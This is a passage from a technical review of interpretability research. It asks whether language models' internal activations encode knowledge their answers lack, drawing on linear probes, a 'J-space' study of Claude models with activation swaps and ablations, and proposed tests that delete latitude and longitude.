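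*Revealing economic facts* (2025) made a similar comparison for statistics about firms and geographic areas, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often gave better estimates than the language model's own answers, especially for less common statistics. The known values give the linear model an advantage because they show how large a typical answer is. But transfer learning also beat the models' answers, even though it used no known values for the statistic being estimated.

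El-Shangiti and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B allow a rough comparison between a latitude probe and the model's own answers. Their probe had an R² above 0.8. If its errors follow a bell curve, that is enough to put about 85% of random pairs of places in the right order, but the model answered only 56% of latitude comparisons correctly. This suggests a large gap, although their pairs may have been harder than random ones. A more direct test would ask the model for each place's latitude and score both its answer and the probe's prediction against the true value. Gurnee and Tegmark put that question in the prompt but recorded only the activations.

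Probes can also predict a model's numerical answer before the model has written any of it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), probes recovered the answer's order of magnitude and the mean and median of the answers the model might give. They were less accurate at predicting the answer that results from choosing the most likely token at each step. The probes were predicting the model's own answers, whether or not those were correct, so these results don't show that the model's activations contain knowledge missing from its answers.

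### Guiding the output without being stated

A value can guide a model's output without being stated. For example, the OLMo 2 models' choice of verb tense implied a different current year from the one they gave when asked.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, studies this kind of separation in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The method measures how a small change to an activation affects the final layer:

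J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in a chosen layer, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average is over a thousand prompts. Combining J with the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the set of activations formed by combining a few of these directions. Typically, about 25 directions are active at once.

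They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation lay in the J-space. Yet when they swapped this part for the matching part of another item's representation, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation had this effect in only 5%. A probe can draw on the whole activation, so it may recover a value mostly from the part that has little effect on what the model reports.

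The clearest example with a quantity uses the length of a line of text. The researchers gave the model the same passage with three different tasks:

- When the model had to continue the passage, it broke lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break.
- When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65.
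- When they asked for the first letter of the count, the exchange changed the answer from F to S.

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model therefore used the line length without putting it into a form it could report, and produced that form when a question required it.

A value in the J-space can also influence an answer without appearing in the text. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-space readout in that order across the layers. In another example, replacing France's direction with China's changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent all at once. This edit changes which country the model is answering about, so it doesn't test whether the model has coordinates for either country.

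The method can miss the many concepts that need several tokens, because each direction corresponds to a single token. In a larger set of swaps covering countries, months, animals and number words, the country swaps were the most reliable and the number-word swaps did poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside its workspace in a form that the directions for number words don't capture.

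### Removing a representation and keeping the language

To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores on tasks such as judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

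Fluent language therefore doesn't depend on most of what the J-space contains. But the experiment removed whichever concepts were active at each token, rather than one body of knowledge such as geography.

The earlier line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku removed a single quantity, the character count, and the damage was mostly limited to line breaks. The taxi model also kept making legal moves without its compass, but it had no general language ability to damage.

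Researchers could run the same test on a map by deleting latitude and longitude, as Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical properties from BERT, with random deletions as a control. They would then test the model on distances and directions, grammar, and other facts about the same places. The deletion may also remove other information, because country accounts for much of how these models represent places. If deleting latitude also left a model unable to name the language people speak in Oslo, its map would not be separate from its other information about the city.
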